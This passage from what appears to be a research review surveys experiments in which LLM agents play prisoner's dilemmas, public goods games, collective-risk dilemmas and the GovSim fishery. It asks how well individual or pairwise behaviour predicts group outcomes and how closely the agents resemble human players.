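Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the test with newer models in two single-author preprints from 2026, each with 500 runs per condition. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* covers GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and *Not a Monolith* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1. From a balanced start without noise, aggression won in at most 27 per cent of runs for any model and prompt, so the earlier result seems to hold for these models.

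Whether cooperative or neutral agents win most often is less certain. Cooperative agents did so in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt in the first preprint and in 6 of 12 in the second. However, many of these results were near-ties, and the second count rose to 9 when a different model coded a sample of the strategies.

A better predictor, found in the payoff tables, is how often a model's aggressive strategies cooperated with each other. The table below ranks the ten models by this rate, using the default prompt without noise, and gives the share of balanced populations that aggressive strategies took over. GLM-5.1's takeover rate is approximate because it comes from the average that Zúñiga Bolívar reports for the four Chinese models.

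| Model | Cooperation between aggressive strategies | Aggressive takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1% | 2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 28% | about 8% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 14% |

The least compromising strategies spread least. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies never cooperated, so reciprocating opponents stopped cooperating with them, and they earned only 43 per cent as much as its cooperative strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies earned 81 per cent as much as its cooperative ones, so they could take over by chance more often. Testing how harshly a model plays when told to be aggressive might therefore mislead a company that wants to avoid aggressive takeovers.

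In this simulation, a measurement from pairs predicts fairly well how ten models rank on a population outcome. But the simulation calculates that outcome from the results of pair matches, so some relationship between the two is built in. The simulation doesn't test whether the agents would behave differently in a real population.

### Dilemmas in groups of up to 256

Reciprocity protects cooperative agents less well in groups than in pairs, because punishing one defector also hurts everyone else. The 2026 study by Willis and colleagues covers larger groups, using the doubled public goods game and the fishery described earlier, and a collective-risk dilemma. In the collective-risk dilemma, each player keeps a token or contributes it, and everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes. The group does best when exactly half contribute, since further contributions add nothing.

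The February 2026 version covers six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. The researchers asked each model for up to 512 "collective" and 512 "exploitative" strategies per game, without defining either word. They formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents, each from a single model's strategies, and varied how many agents were exploitative. Games lasted 20 rounds, and welfare was the average payoff per agent per round.

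In the public goods game, groups of only Claude's exploitative strategies always defected and earned the minimum. DeepSeek's exploitative strategies still cooperated enough to achieve good welfare. With Gemini and GPT, welfare rose above the level of an all-exploitative group only when most of the strategies were collective. Mistral's results hardly depended on the attitude in the prompt.

In the collective-risk dilemma, Gemini and Claude did best with roughly equal numbers of collective and exploitative strategies, because collective strategies alone contributed too much. GPT did very badly in groups of 16 or more. Some of its strategies assumed that players would take turns contributing, for example with even-numbered players contributing in even rounds, although the prompt had ruled out such schedules. When others did not follow the schedule, these strategies defected to punish them.

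The fishery was the hardest game, because a single round in which everyone takes the double share empties it. Claude's strategies achieved the best possible outcome at every group size, but only when all of them were collective. Unless most strategies were collective rather than exploitative, Gemini, Claude and GPT came close to the worst outcome, while Llama and Mistral did better. All models did worse as the groups grew, which fits the smaller return on each member's restraint in larger groups.

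To simulate how users might choose among these options, the researchers gave each of 512 agents one of the six models and one of the two attitudes. The agents played in random groups of 4 or 64. In each generation, the 64 highest earners kept their strategies. Each of the others copied the model and attitude of an agent chosen with probability proportional to its payoff, with a 10 per cent chance of a random change. A run stopped when one combination reached 75 per cent of the population, or after 200 generations. The next table shows the most common combination at the end and the number of runs, out of 100, in which it came first. Welfare is the population's position on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent).

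| Game | Most common in groups of 4 | Welfare | Most common in groups of 64 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude, exploitative (100) | 20% | Claude, exploitative (100) | 12% |
| Collective risk | Claude and GPT, exploitative (50 each) | 52% | Claude, exploitative (100) | 20% |
| Fishery | Gemini, collective (91) | 73% | Claude, exploitative (98) | 5% |

In the fishery, an agent earns 40 over 20 rounds if everyone shows restraint, and 4 if everyone takes the double share in the first round. Welfare of 5 per cent corresponds to earnings of about 6, so most of the large groups probably destroyed their stock early. The winners in the small groups are less certain because no combination reached 75 per cent.

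Willis and colleagues attribute the good result in the small fisheries partly to how agents are grouped. If half of all agents are collective, about one in 16 groups of four contains only collective agents. Such a group earns much more than the others, so many agents copy its members. A random group of 64 would almost never contain only collective agents.

### How strongly agents imitate success

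In a later revision, Willis and colleagues used newer versions of Gemini and GPT (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) with Claude Haiku 4.5, and replaced the copying procedure with the Fermi rule. An agent that earned $\pi_i$ compares itself with one that earned $\pi_j$ and copies it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\pi_j - \pi_i)}}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how strongly agents respond to payoffs. If the other agent earned half a point more, the probability of copying is 53 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$ and 88 per cent at $\beta = 4$. The researchers ran the simulation with both values:

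| Game and group size | Collective agents, weak selection | Collective agents, strong selection | Welfare, weak selection | Welfare, strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53% | 18% | 71% | 49% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 26% | 24% | 67% | 56% |
| Fishery, 4 | 61% | 12% | 83% | 94% |
| Public goods, 64 | 23% | 4% | 19% | 1% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24% | 3% | 26% | 24% |
| Fishery, 64 | 36% | 6% | 24% | 8% |

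The forecast for large groups is bad under either assumption. For small groups, it depends much more on the game and the strength of selection. Having each agent play 16 games per generation instead of four hardly changed the results.

In the small fisheries, strong selection almost eliminated collective agents, yet welfare rose to 94 per cent. Gemini's selfish strategies made up 87 per cent of the final population, and in groups of four they preserved the stock well. They were much more likely than the other models' selfish strategies to cooperate in the first round, which matters because one bad round can destroy the stock. In groups of 64, the same strategies made up only 4 per cent of the final population, and welfare fell to 8 per cent. A developer who tested Gemini only in groups of four would have expected its selfish agents to be safe.

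The February version concluded that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents pursue their own gain. Zúñiga Bolívar says this may conflict with the fact that cooperation still succeeds among newer models playing in pairs, and suggests that the selection rule or the population size might explain the conflict. The difference between the games may be enough to explain it, because tit-for-tat works much better against one opponent than against 63.

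### Cultural evolution with live agents

In the studies above, code makes the decisions during play. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), the language models decide each move themselves. They play the donor game, in which agents meet in random pairs and one of each pair may give resources to the other, who receives double the amount. Agents start with 10 units, swap roles every round and never meet the same partner twice. A donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. If everyone always gave everything away, the average holding after 12 rounds would be 30,720 units.

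Each population had 12 agents running on the same model, and each agent first wrote a one-sentence strategy. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the process continued for ten generations.

Over five runs per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations finished with the most resources, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash's and then GPT-4o's. Only Claude's populations became reliably more cooperative on average over the generations. Claude's first agents were not much more generous on average than Gemini's, so initial generosity does not explain most of the difference between these two models. Claude's later strategies included increasingly detailed rules for rewarding generous recipients and giving less to stingy ones.

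Even Claude failed to build cooperation in two of its five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 44 and 47 per cent of its resources in those runs, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that initial donations must pass a threshold for cooperation to develop, as in the theoretical models with tipping points. However, even if initial donations were unrelated to success, the two failed runs would have the two lowest initial donations one time in ten.

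It is also uncertain how much of the improvement comes from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations could therefore rise or fall across generations because of how a model rewrites advice, even if survival were random. Vallinder and Hughes proposed testing this by placing new agents in a population that stays the same, but did not run the test.

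*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) criticises the experiment for giving agents centrally supplied information about others and for using a game of finite length, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. The finite length matters less than it might, because the agents did not know how many rounds they would play. The ranking of the models has also not held up well in later work. GPT-4o came last in this experiment, but GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's first preprint. The two studies used different games, however.

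### Fixed strategies and live decisions

An evolutionary forecast depends on the imitation rule as well as on the models. Adding 10 points to every payoff leaves the replicator equation unchanged, because only differences from the average matter. In a Moran process, a cooperative agent that earns 1.99 is about 5 per cent more likely to be copied than an aggressive agent that earns 1.89, but adding 10 points to both payoffs would reduce that advantage to about 1 per cent and make the outcome close to random. Real users may also not know what others earn, and Willis and colleagues point out that their simulation leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs.

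Payoff tables also contain only averages, so they cannot be used to predict inequality among agents with the same strategy. In the yard-sale model, agents follow identical rules and make fair bets but end up with extremely unequal wealth. A table of their average payoffs would show them all as equal.

The larger difference is between a strategy written in advance and a model that decides as it plays. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* studies models that decide as they play in a population subject to selection. Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros put two agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and two on GPT-4o Mini into a population of 24 that also included classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. The simulation had five phases, and after each of the first four, agents reproduced according to their average score. The prompt stated the probability that a match would end after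 each round.

When a match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, the two models cooperated at similar rates, Gemini in 85 per cent of rounds and GPT in 88 per cent. At 75 per cent, when most matches lasted only one round, Gemini cooperated in 2 per cent and GPT in 96 per cent. Gemini grew from 2 agents to 16, while GPT had died out by the third phase. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the change in Gemini's behaviour is very large. A prewritten program could adapt this way only if its code accounted for match length. Nobody could have predicted from a payoff table of the longer matches that Gemini would take over in the shorter ones.

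## Comparisons with human groups playing the same games

Economists and psychologists have run many of these games with groups of people and recorded both what each person chose and how the group fared. Researchers can therefore have language models play the same games and compare their individual choices and group results with those of people.

Whether agents behave like people is a separate question from whether their individual behaviour predicts what groups of their copies do. For example, agents that always defect are unlike people, but we can predict that a group of them will always defect. Most of these studies were designed to measure resemblance to people, although some of their data also bear on prediction.

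### Similar groups made of different individuals

In 2012, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues published an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on two networks. On a lattice, 625 players had four neighbours each, and on an uneven network, 604 players had between 2 and 16. In each round, players chose one move to play against all their neighbours. A player earned 7 from each cooperating neighbour by cooperating or 10 by defecting, and earned nothing from defecting neighbours. Theorists had expected the uneven network to promote cooperation, but cooperation settled at similar levels on both.

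*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* repeats this experiment with language models on the same networks. The prompt called the two moves GREEN and BROWN, told each agent to maximise its own earnings, and described its neighbours as human. The researchers report that this description substantially affected the agents' behaviour.

The researchers first ran nine open-weight models on the lattice. Cooperation differed greatly between the models. Llama 4 came closest to the human data, within eight points of the average cooperation rate, so they used it for their main analyses. Its human-like level of cooperation on the lattice is therefore partly a result of how it was chosen. If nine models' cooperation rates fell at random between 0 and 100 per cent, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one was within ten points of the human average. The uneven network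 and the behaviour of individuals are fairer tests because the researchers did not use them to choose the model.

They also ran both networks with changing partners, rewiring the connections every round but keeping each player's number of neighbours the same. The table gives average cooperation rates and the standard deviation, in percentage points, of the individual players' rates.

| Network | People, average | Llama 4, average | People, spread | Llama 4, spread |
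|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Uneven, fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Lattice, rewired | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven, rewired | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

Llama 4 reproduced the similarity between the two fixed networks, as well as the early fall and later levelling-off of cooperation. But its agents usually differed from each other much less than people did. The exception was the fixed uneven network, probably because some agents there had two neighbours and others had 16. The researchers also modelled hypothetical players who all cooperated independently at the human average rate. In three of the four conditions, these players matched the distribution of individual human rates better than Llama 4 did, although they had the advantage of starting from the correct average.

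The agents also followed a different response rule. On the fixed lattice, people repeated their last move 64 per cent of the time and Llama 4 agents 58 per cent. Over a long game, players switch from cooperation to defection about as often as they switch back, so these figures and the averages in the table give a rough estimate of each rule:

| | Cooperates after cooperating | Cooperates after defecting |
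|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 28% |
| Llama 4 | 28% | 30% |

People who had just cooperated were nearly twice as likely to cooperate in the next round as people who had just defected. The agents' own last move made almost no difference to their next one. After a defection, cooperating neighbours also had the opposite effect on Llama 4 agents on the lattice to the one they had on people.

Some people in the original experiment seemed to play without a stable strategy, so the researchers replaced some agents with players that chose at random. They mainly replaced 20 per cent of the agents, but tried up to 90 per cent on the lattice. Errors in the table below are in percentage points. The error in individual rates is the average gap between people and simulated players of the same rank, with each group ranked from least to most cooperative.

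| Random players | Error in group's cooperation over time | Error in individual rates | Error in response after cooperating | Error in response after defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.8 | 10.1 | 39.7 | 23.7 |
| 20% | 10.9 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 18.0 |
| 60% | 4.9 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 13.7 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 11.9 | 3.5 | 18.1 |

With 20 per cent random players, the group's fluctuations also followed the human ones more closely, but the response after a defection was still in the wrong direction. On the fixed uneven network, the simulation matched individual human rates slightly less well. It fitted the human group best when Llama 4 controlled only 40 per cent of the players. Random players cooperate half the time after cooperating, about as often as people did, so they improve the fit partly by replacing the language model's rule with one closer to people's. The improvement is therefore weak evidence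 that Llama 4 plays like a person with some noise added.

The researchers ran most conditions only once, but 20 repetitions on each fixed network gave consistent results. They measured individuals and groups in the same runs, so their data don't show whether a separate small game would have predicted Llama 4's cooperation on the networks.

### Fixed and changing partners

On both networks, people cooperated about eight percentage points more with fixed neighbours than with changing ones. Llama 4 cooperated five points more with fixed neighbours on the lattice but five points less on the uneven network. The decrease on the uneven network resembles the result of the 100-round games described earlier, in which models also cooperated slightly less when their opponent stayed the same.

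Han, Battu and colleagues (2024), in *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, found a clearer reversal in two older models. They repeated a 2014 human experiment in which players were arranged in a ring and paid to benefit their neighbours. People sustained cooperation when the benefit divided by the cost exceeded the number of neighbours. In the main comparison, each player had two neighbours and the benefit was six times the cost, so a fixed ring should have helped sustain cooperation.

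The fixed ring helped people cooperate, but GPT-4 cooperated more in groups with random partners. GPT-3.5 stayed near 50 per cent and tended to alternate between higher and lower cooperation from one round to the next. Each condition had only five runs, with eight agents in this comparison and 25 in a shorter version of the game. The prompt also told the models to pretend to be human, so the results may partly reflect their imitation of how a person would play.

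Han and colleagues also tested single agents, giving each one four scripted neighbours that all cooperated at first and then began defecting one by one. This test could have linked individual behaviour to the group results, but the paper describes the outcome inconsistently. According to the results section, both GPT-4 and Claude almost stopped cooperating once three neighbours defected, but according to the discussion, only GPT-4 and Mistral's model adapted, while the others, including Claude, played at random.

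In both accounts, GPT-4 reacted to defectors, which could explain its trouble on the ring. Each agent on the ring makes a single move that applies to both neighbours. As in a public goods game, punishing one therefore also hurts the other, who may then defect too. Without a test of how far such retaliation spread, this is only a possible explanation.

### Human openings, different endings

In public goods experiments, people typically contribute about half of their money at first and much less by the end. Many are conditional cooperators, who give more when others do. If they give slightly less than the others gave, contributions fall over time. For example, if everybody gives 80 per cent of the others' average from the previous round, contributions drop from 50 per cent to about 7 per cent by the tenth round.

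*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether language models repeat this pattern. It covers twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, eleven of which completed the public goods game. Four copies of a model each received 20 points per round for ten rounds, and every point contributed returned 0.4 points to each of the four. The human reference values were contributions of 50 per cent in the first round and 15 per cent in the last. Bin Tareaf counted a model as equivalent to humans if its average contribution was reliably within ten percentage points of the human value.

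The same benchmark includes a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies, which makes it possible to compare each model's behaviour in pairs and groups:

| Model | Cooperation in pairs | First-round contribution | Last-round contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 57% | 79% |
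| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 40% | 48% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7% | 50% | 89% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 83% | 53% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 54% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 55% | 97% |

Eight of the eleven models started at the human level of contributions, but none finished there. Contributions rose in seven models, stayed the same in three and fell only in Qwen3-32B, which started far below the human level. Contributions from a simple program that imitates conditional cooperators fell from 48 to 7 per cent in the same game, so the game allows a human-like decline.

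Cooperation in pairs also poorly predicted contributions in groups of four. The averages in the table give a rank correlation of about −0.2 between pair cooperation and last-round contributions, which is indistinguishable from zero with eleven models. Qwen3-4B never cooperated in pairs but always contributed everything in groups, while Qwen3-32B cooperated in 95 per cent of pair rounds but ended up contributing nothing in groups.

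This is evidence against predicting even a closely related group game from an average rate, but it is limited by the quality of the measurements. Nine of the eleven models cooperated at least 83 per cent of the time in pairs, so their rates varied little. The pair rates also depended on irrelevant details, which could hide a real relationship between the two games. Listing the two moves in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points and Llama 3.1's by 40.

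### Punishment

In another version of the game, agents could spend points to punish each other after every round, and each point spent removed three from the target. This option raised contributions in the human experiment that the benchmark uses for comparison. Bin Tareaf could test the option's effect in nine models. It significantly lowered last-round contributions in four of them, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment.

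Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between spending on punishment and the change in contributions was −0.84. Unlike cooperation in pairs, a model's spending on punishment was closely related to a group outcome, although the agents reacted to punishment in the opposite way from people.

But the correlation comes from behaviour inside one game, so it isn't yet a forecast. Falling contributions may lead agents to punish more, which would make the amount of punishment partly a result of the collapse. The eleven models also include Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B, which never punished anyone and whose contributions didn't change. That is expected, since the option to punish made no practical difference to their games. These two models help produce a strong correlation without showing how agents respond to being punished.

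A researcher could test whether punishment causes lower contributions, rather than the reverse, by having scripted members punish an agent at random and recording its next contribution. If the agent reliably gave less after being punished, the researcher could use that response, along with the agent's own tendency to punish, to forecast a group's contributions before running it.

### A human-like convention without a human-like process

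In the benchmark's naming game, some groups were predictable but reached their outcome in an unusual way. Groups of 24 agents had to settle on one of ten names, as human groups reliably do, and ten of the twelve models managed it. But with five of the fastest models, agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first twenty meetings, so asking one agent for a name would have been enough to forecast the group's convention.

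Every agent had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent its own shuffled list, these five models still converged on the same names, but they needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50. Their agents therefore shared a preference for certain names, and seeing them in the same order had sped up agreement. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' naming game, by contrast, a single first choice did little to predict the result.

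Groups of models also differed from human groups in how large a committed minority had to be to overturn an established convention. In human experiments, a minority of 21 to 25 per cent could do it. Of seven models for which the benchmark gives an estimate, the minority had to be 20 per cent for two and at least 30 per cent for five.

### Reacting too strongly

A group can also fail when everyone wants the same thing. In Group Binary Search, each player picks a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target within 15 rounds. Players don't see each other's numbers. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in one version, by how much.

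Individual reactions have different consequences in groups of different sizes. Suppose that each of $n$ players changes their own number by a share $a$ of the reported error $e$. The new error is

$$e' = (1 - na)\,e.$$

If each player corrects half of the group's error, two players solve the game in the next round. Four players overshoot by as much as they had fallen short, and keep swinging back and forth. Five players miss by more each round. Judging this reaction by how well it works in a pair would therefore lead to the wrong prediction for these larger groups.

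*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared human groups of 2 to 17 players with groups of DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. When players knew how far off the group's total was, human groups corrected about 77 per cent of the error per round on average, while model groups corrected about 139 per cent. At those rates, a total that was 20 too low would be about 5 too low in the next round for people but about 8 too high for the models.

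People also changed their numbers less often as they approached the target. In groups of at least ten, 19 per cent of players kept the same number throughout a game with numerical feedback, which left the others fewer players to coordinate with. No agent in the main experiments did this. Human groups needed fewer rounds as they played more games, while the models usually improved little or not at all.

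Yet some of the models' groups did better than people. When players learned only the direction of the error, DeepSeek-V3 reasoning step by step needed an average of 6.7 rounds in groups of two or three, compared with 9.3 for people. In groups of four to seven, it needed 7.6 rounds and people needed 10.8. These averages count unsolved games as 15 rounds. With numerical feedback, people were faster in the smallest groups, needing 4.3 rounds compared with the model's 5.4. Groups of models can therefore perform well even when their members behave very differently from people, but whether they outperform people depends on the information that players receive.

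Maini and colleagues then changed an individual tendency directly by training Qwen2.5-14B with rewards for keeping its previous number, provided that another model judged its reasons coherent. Its probability of keeping its number rose from near zero to nearly 100 per cent during training. Groups of copies from the middle of training often solved more games, and in fewer rounds, than groups from the beginning or end.

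A simple case shows why moderation can help. Suppose four players each either stay put or correct the whole error. The group hits the target only if exactly one player moves. It never does so if all four always move or all four always stay, but it does in about 42 per cent of rounds if each moves with probability one quarter.

This is better evidence of a link between individuals and groups than a correlation across untrained models, because the researchers changed the agents and then observed the groups. But the training may have changed the agents' reasoning as well as their tendency to stay, and each comparison covers only 15 games. If success is highest at intermediate levels of staying, studies that compare many models could find an ordinary correlation close to zero between staying and success, even though staying has a large effect.

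### Individual habits and a shared target

The most direct forecasts of group outcomes come from the collective-risk dilemma in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026). Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the total reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, even slightly, everyone risks losing all their savings, with a probability that the players know.

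An equal split of the target costs each player 20 and leaves them with 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 36 on average when the risk is 10 per cent, so the target isn't worth reaching. At 90 per cent they keep only 4 on average, and the equal split is much better. The two options are worth the same at 50 per cent. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

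Huynh and colleagues ran six copies of each of five models at eleven levels of risk from 0 to 100 per cent. The table gives the average contribution per agent over the whole game and the share of all games that reached the target.

| Model | Contribution at zero risk | Contribution at 10% and 90% risk, averaged | Games that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 98% |
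| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 70% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 100% |

All the models except Grok, whose contributions were less stable, gave almost the same amount at low and high risk. Four of the five contributed at zero risk, when a contribution lowers the giver's payoff and helps nobody. When told that only their own final payoff mattered, Claude and Gemini gave almost nothing at zero risk. With that instruction, GPT-5.6 Luna was the only model that gave little at 10 per cent risk (7.7 units) and an equal share at 90 per cent (20.1).

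Questioning the models about the game would not have revealed this. Claude, Gemini and GPT usually answered correctly when the researchers asked whether contributing or keeping the money would pay more. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions hardly did. Huynh and colleagues note that a very cautious player might contribute even at low risk, but caution cannot explain contributing at zero risk.

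The models did respond to their partners. When one agent played with five scripted partners that always gave the same amount, the partners' behaviour explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. The risk, alone or combined with the partners' behaviour, explained at most 5 per cent.

These single-agent tests also predict some group outcomes well. With five scripted partners who always gave 2, Qwen3 gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. Six such agents would contribute 108 and miss the target, and groups of Qwen3 agents did miss it in 98 per cent of games. Gemini reached the target every time with the same scripted partners, and so did every group of Gemini agents. The two models' results differed because Qwen3's contributions depended on the round number. A forecaster who looked only at averages might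 have expected similar results, since Qwen3's average contribution was only about 8 per cent below Gemini's.

The same arithmetic is less accurate for mixed groups. Five Gemini agents and one Qwen3 agent should contribute 118 units in total and fail. They failed in 19 of 30 games, but in the other 11 some agents must have contributed more than usual. Five Qwen3 agents contributing 18 each would need another 30 units from a sixth player. Grok usually gives more than that, and most of these groups did reach the target with one Grok agent.

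For other combinations of models, the group's total can't be predicted just by adding up each model's usual contribution. GPT gave about 20 units at positive risk when playing with copies of itself, but only 10.5 when playing with five Grok agents. Claude and Gemini also gave less in such groups, mainly because they stopped once the group reached the target.

The researchers also used the payoffs from mixed groups to simulate imitation. In a population of six, where everyone played in the same group, Qwen3 spread most because it earned more than the others by giving less. At 90 per cent risk, this selection reduced the share of groups that reached the target to 47 per cent, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random groups of six, Gemini did best at moderate and high risk. Individual habits may therefore predict whether a particular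 group succeeds without predicting which model users will end up choosing.

Even the successful forecasts apply only to the prompt used to make them. That prompt contained two phrases that hinted at an equal split. When Huynh and colleagues deleted them, Qwen3's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and its groups began to reach the target. A developer who had tested Qwen3 only with the original prompt would have wrongly predicted that these groups would fail.

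## Simulated societies that differ only in the model

In the games described so far, agents choose between a few moves. Researchers have also built simulated societies in which agents talk, trade, fight and vote, and have run the same society several times, each time with a different model controlling the agents. If nothing else changes, any reliable difference between the runs comes from the model. But few of these studies also test the models in a small game, so they seldom show whether the models' play in such a game would have predicted the difference.

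### A lake shared by five agents

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

1. Each agent privately decides how many tons to catch.
2. The program carries out all the catches at once and tells everyone what each agent took.
3. The agents discuss whatever they like.
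4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months. A small error in judging how much they can safely catch is enough for the agents to destroy the fishery. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the 50 tons left in the lake grow back to 100 each month. If each catches 12, the stock is 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third, when the agents take everything.

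The researchers also gave the agents two other scenarios with the same mathematics, one about shepherds sharing a pasture and one about factory owners polluting a river. They ran each scenario five times per model, for 15 runs per model. The table gives results for eight of the 13 models in the main comparison. The Gini coefficients here are one minus the equality figures the researchers report.

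| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 | 9.3 | 0.06 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 15 | 6.9 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6 of 15 | 6.6 | 0.06 |
| Qwen 110B | 3 of 15 | 4.5 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 15 | 3.9 | 0.09 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 of 15 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 of 15 | 1.0 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 of 15 | 1.0 | 0.43 |

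The five models not shown also failed in every run, and each lasted less than two months on average. The gap between these models and GPT-4o is far too large to be chance, but the order of the top three could easily change if someone repeated the experiment.

Whether the resource collapsed was largely unrelated to how unequally the agents shared it. Claude 3 Haiku's agents emptied the resource in the first month every time, yet they divided it about as evenly as Claude 3 Opus's agents did. Agents that all take the same large share end up equal, so predicting collapse would not have predicted inequality.

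The models also did better with the fishery story than with the pasture or river stories, although the numbers were equivalent. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because it involves only fish, while the other stories require agents to keep track of two things, such as sheep and grass.

The researchers also removed the discussion step for the four models whose societies survived in more than 10 per cent of runs. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22 per cent more. In most conversations, agents had agreed on limits at or below what the resource could sustain.

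In another test, four GPT-4o agents spent three months together before a fifth joined them. The fifth was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The number of runs that lasted the full year fell from 8 to 5 out of 15, which could be chance, but the Gini coefficient rose much more clearly, from 0.06 to 0.28. All five agents ran on the same model, so a single selfish instruction affected inequality more than most of the differences between models in the table did.

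### Skill or disposition

Unlike most studies of whole societies, this one also tested the models separately. Each model answered four sets of 150 problems, and the researchers compared its scores with how long its societies survived. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in survival time that a straight-line fit on the scores explains.

| Test | What the model had to do | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
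| Simulation dynamics | Reason about the basic rules | 0.69 |
| Sustainable action | Choose its own harvest without any discussion | 0.92 |
| Threshold, equal harvests | Calculate the sustainable limit, assuming that everyone harvests the same amount | 0.76 |
| Threshold, own beliefs | Calculate the limit after judging what the others will do | 0.82 |

Three of these tests measure skill, since their questions have right answers that don't depend on the model's dispositions. The harvest choice comes closest to measuring a disposition, and it also tracks survival best. But it counts only sustainable harvests as correct, so a model that tends to conserve fish but miscalculates the sustainable harvest would score as badly as one that tends to take too much.

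A further experiment suggests that miscalculation was a large part of the problem. The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory that gave the correct limit and said the resource would shrink if everyone took more than that. Societies survived four months longer on average. The sentence also prompts agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they do, which the researchers regard as a form of moral reasoning, so it may have changed the agents' priorities as well as correcting their calculations. Giving agents the number without the moral framing would help separate these effects.

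The high $R^2$ values are also due in large part to the gap between models that could barely play and the rest. Most of the models' societies collapsed almost immediately, and the few that did better were mostly run by larger, more capable models. General ability would raise all four test scores and survival together. The values are therefore weak evidence of how well the harvest test would distinguish between equally capable models, and a correlation across so few models is fragile.

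Even the best test ranked the models but did not predict how long their societies would last. No model harvested sustainably more than 30 per cent of the time when choosing alone. If five agents harvested sustainably at that rate, independently of one another, all five would do so in only about one month in 400. A society can survive a month in which one agent takes slightly too much, but it could hardly survive a year of such months. GPT-4o still sustained the resource for 12 months in more than half of its runs, probably because its agents could discuss limits, which they could not do in the harvest test.

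All these models date from 2024 or earlier. As models get better at the arithmetic, differences in skill should matter less and differences in disposition more. Willis and colleagues' fishery results are consistent with this, since Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies did as well as possible only when all of them were collective.

### Attacking and sharing under scarcity

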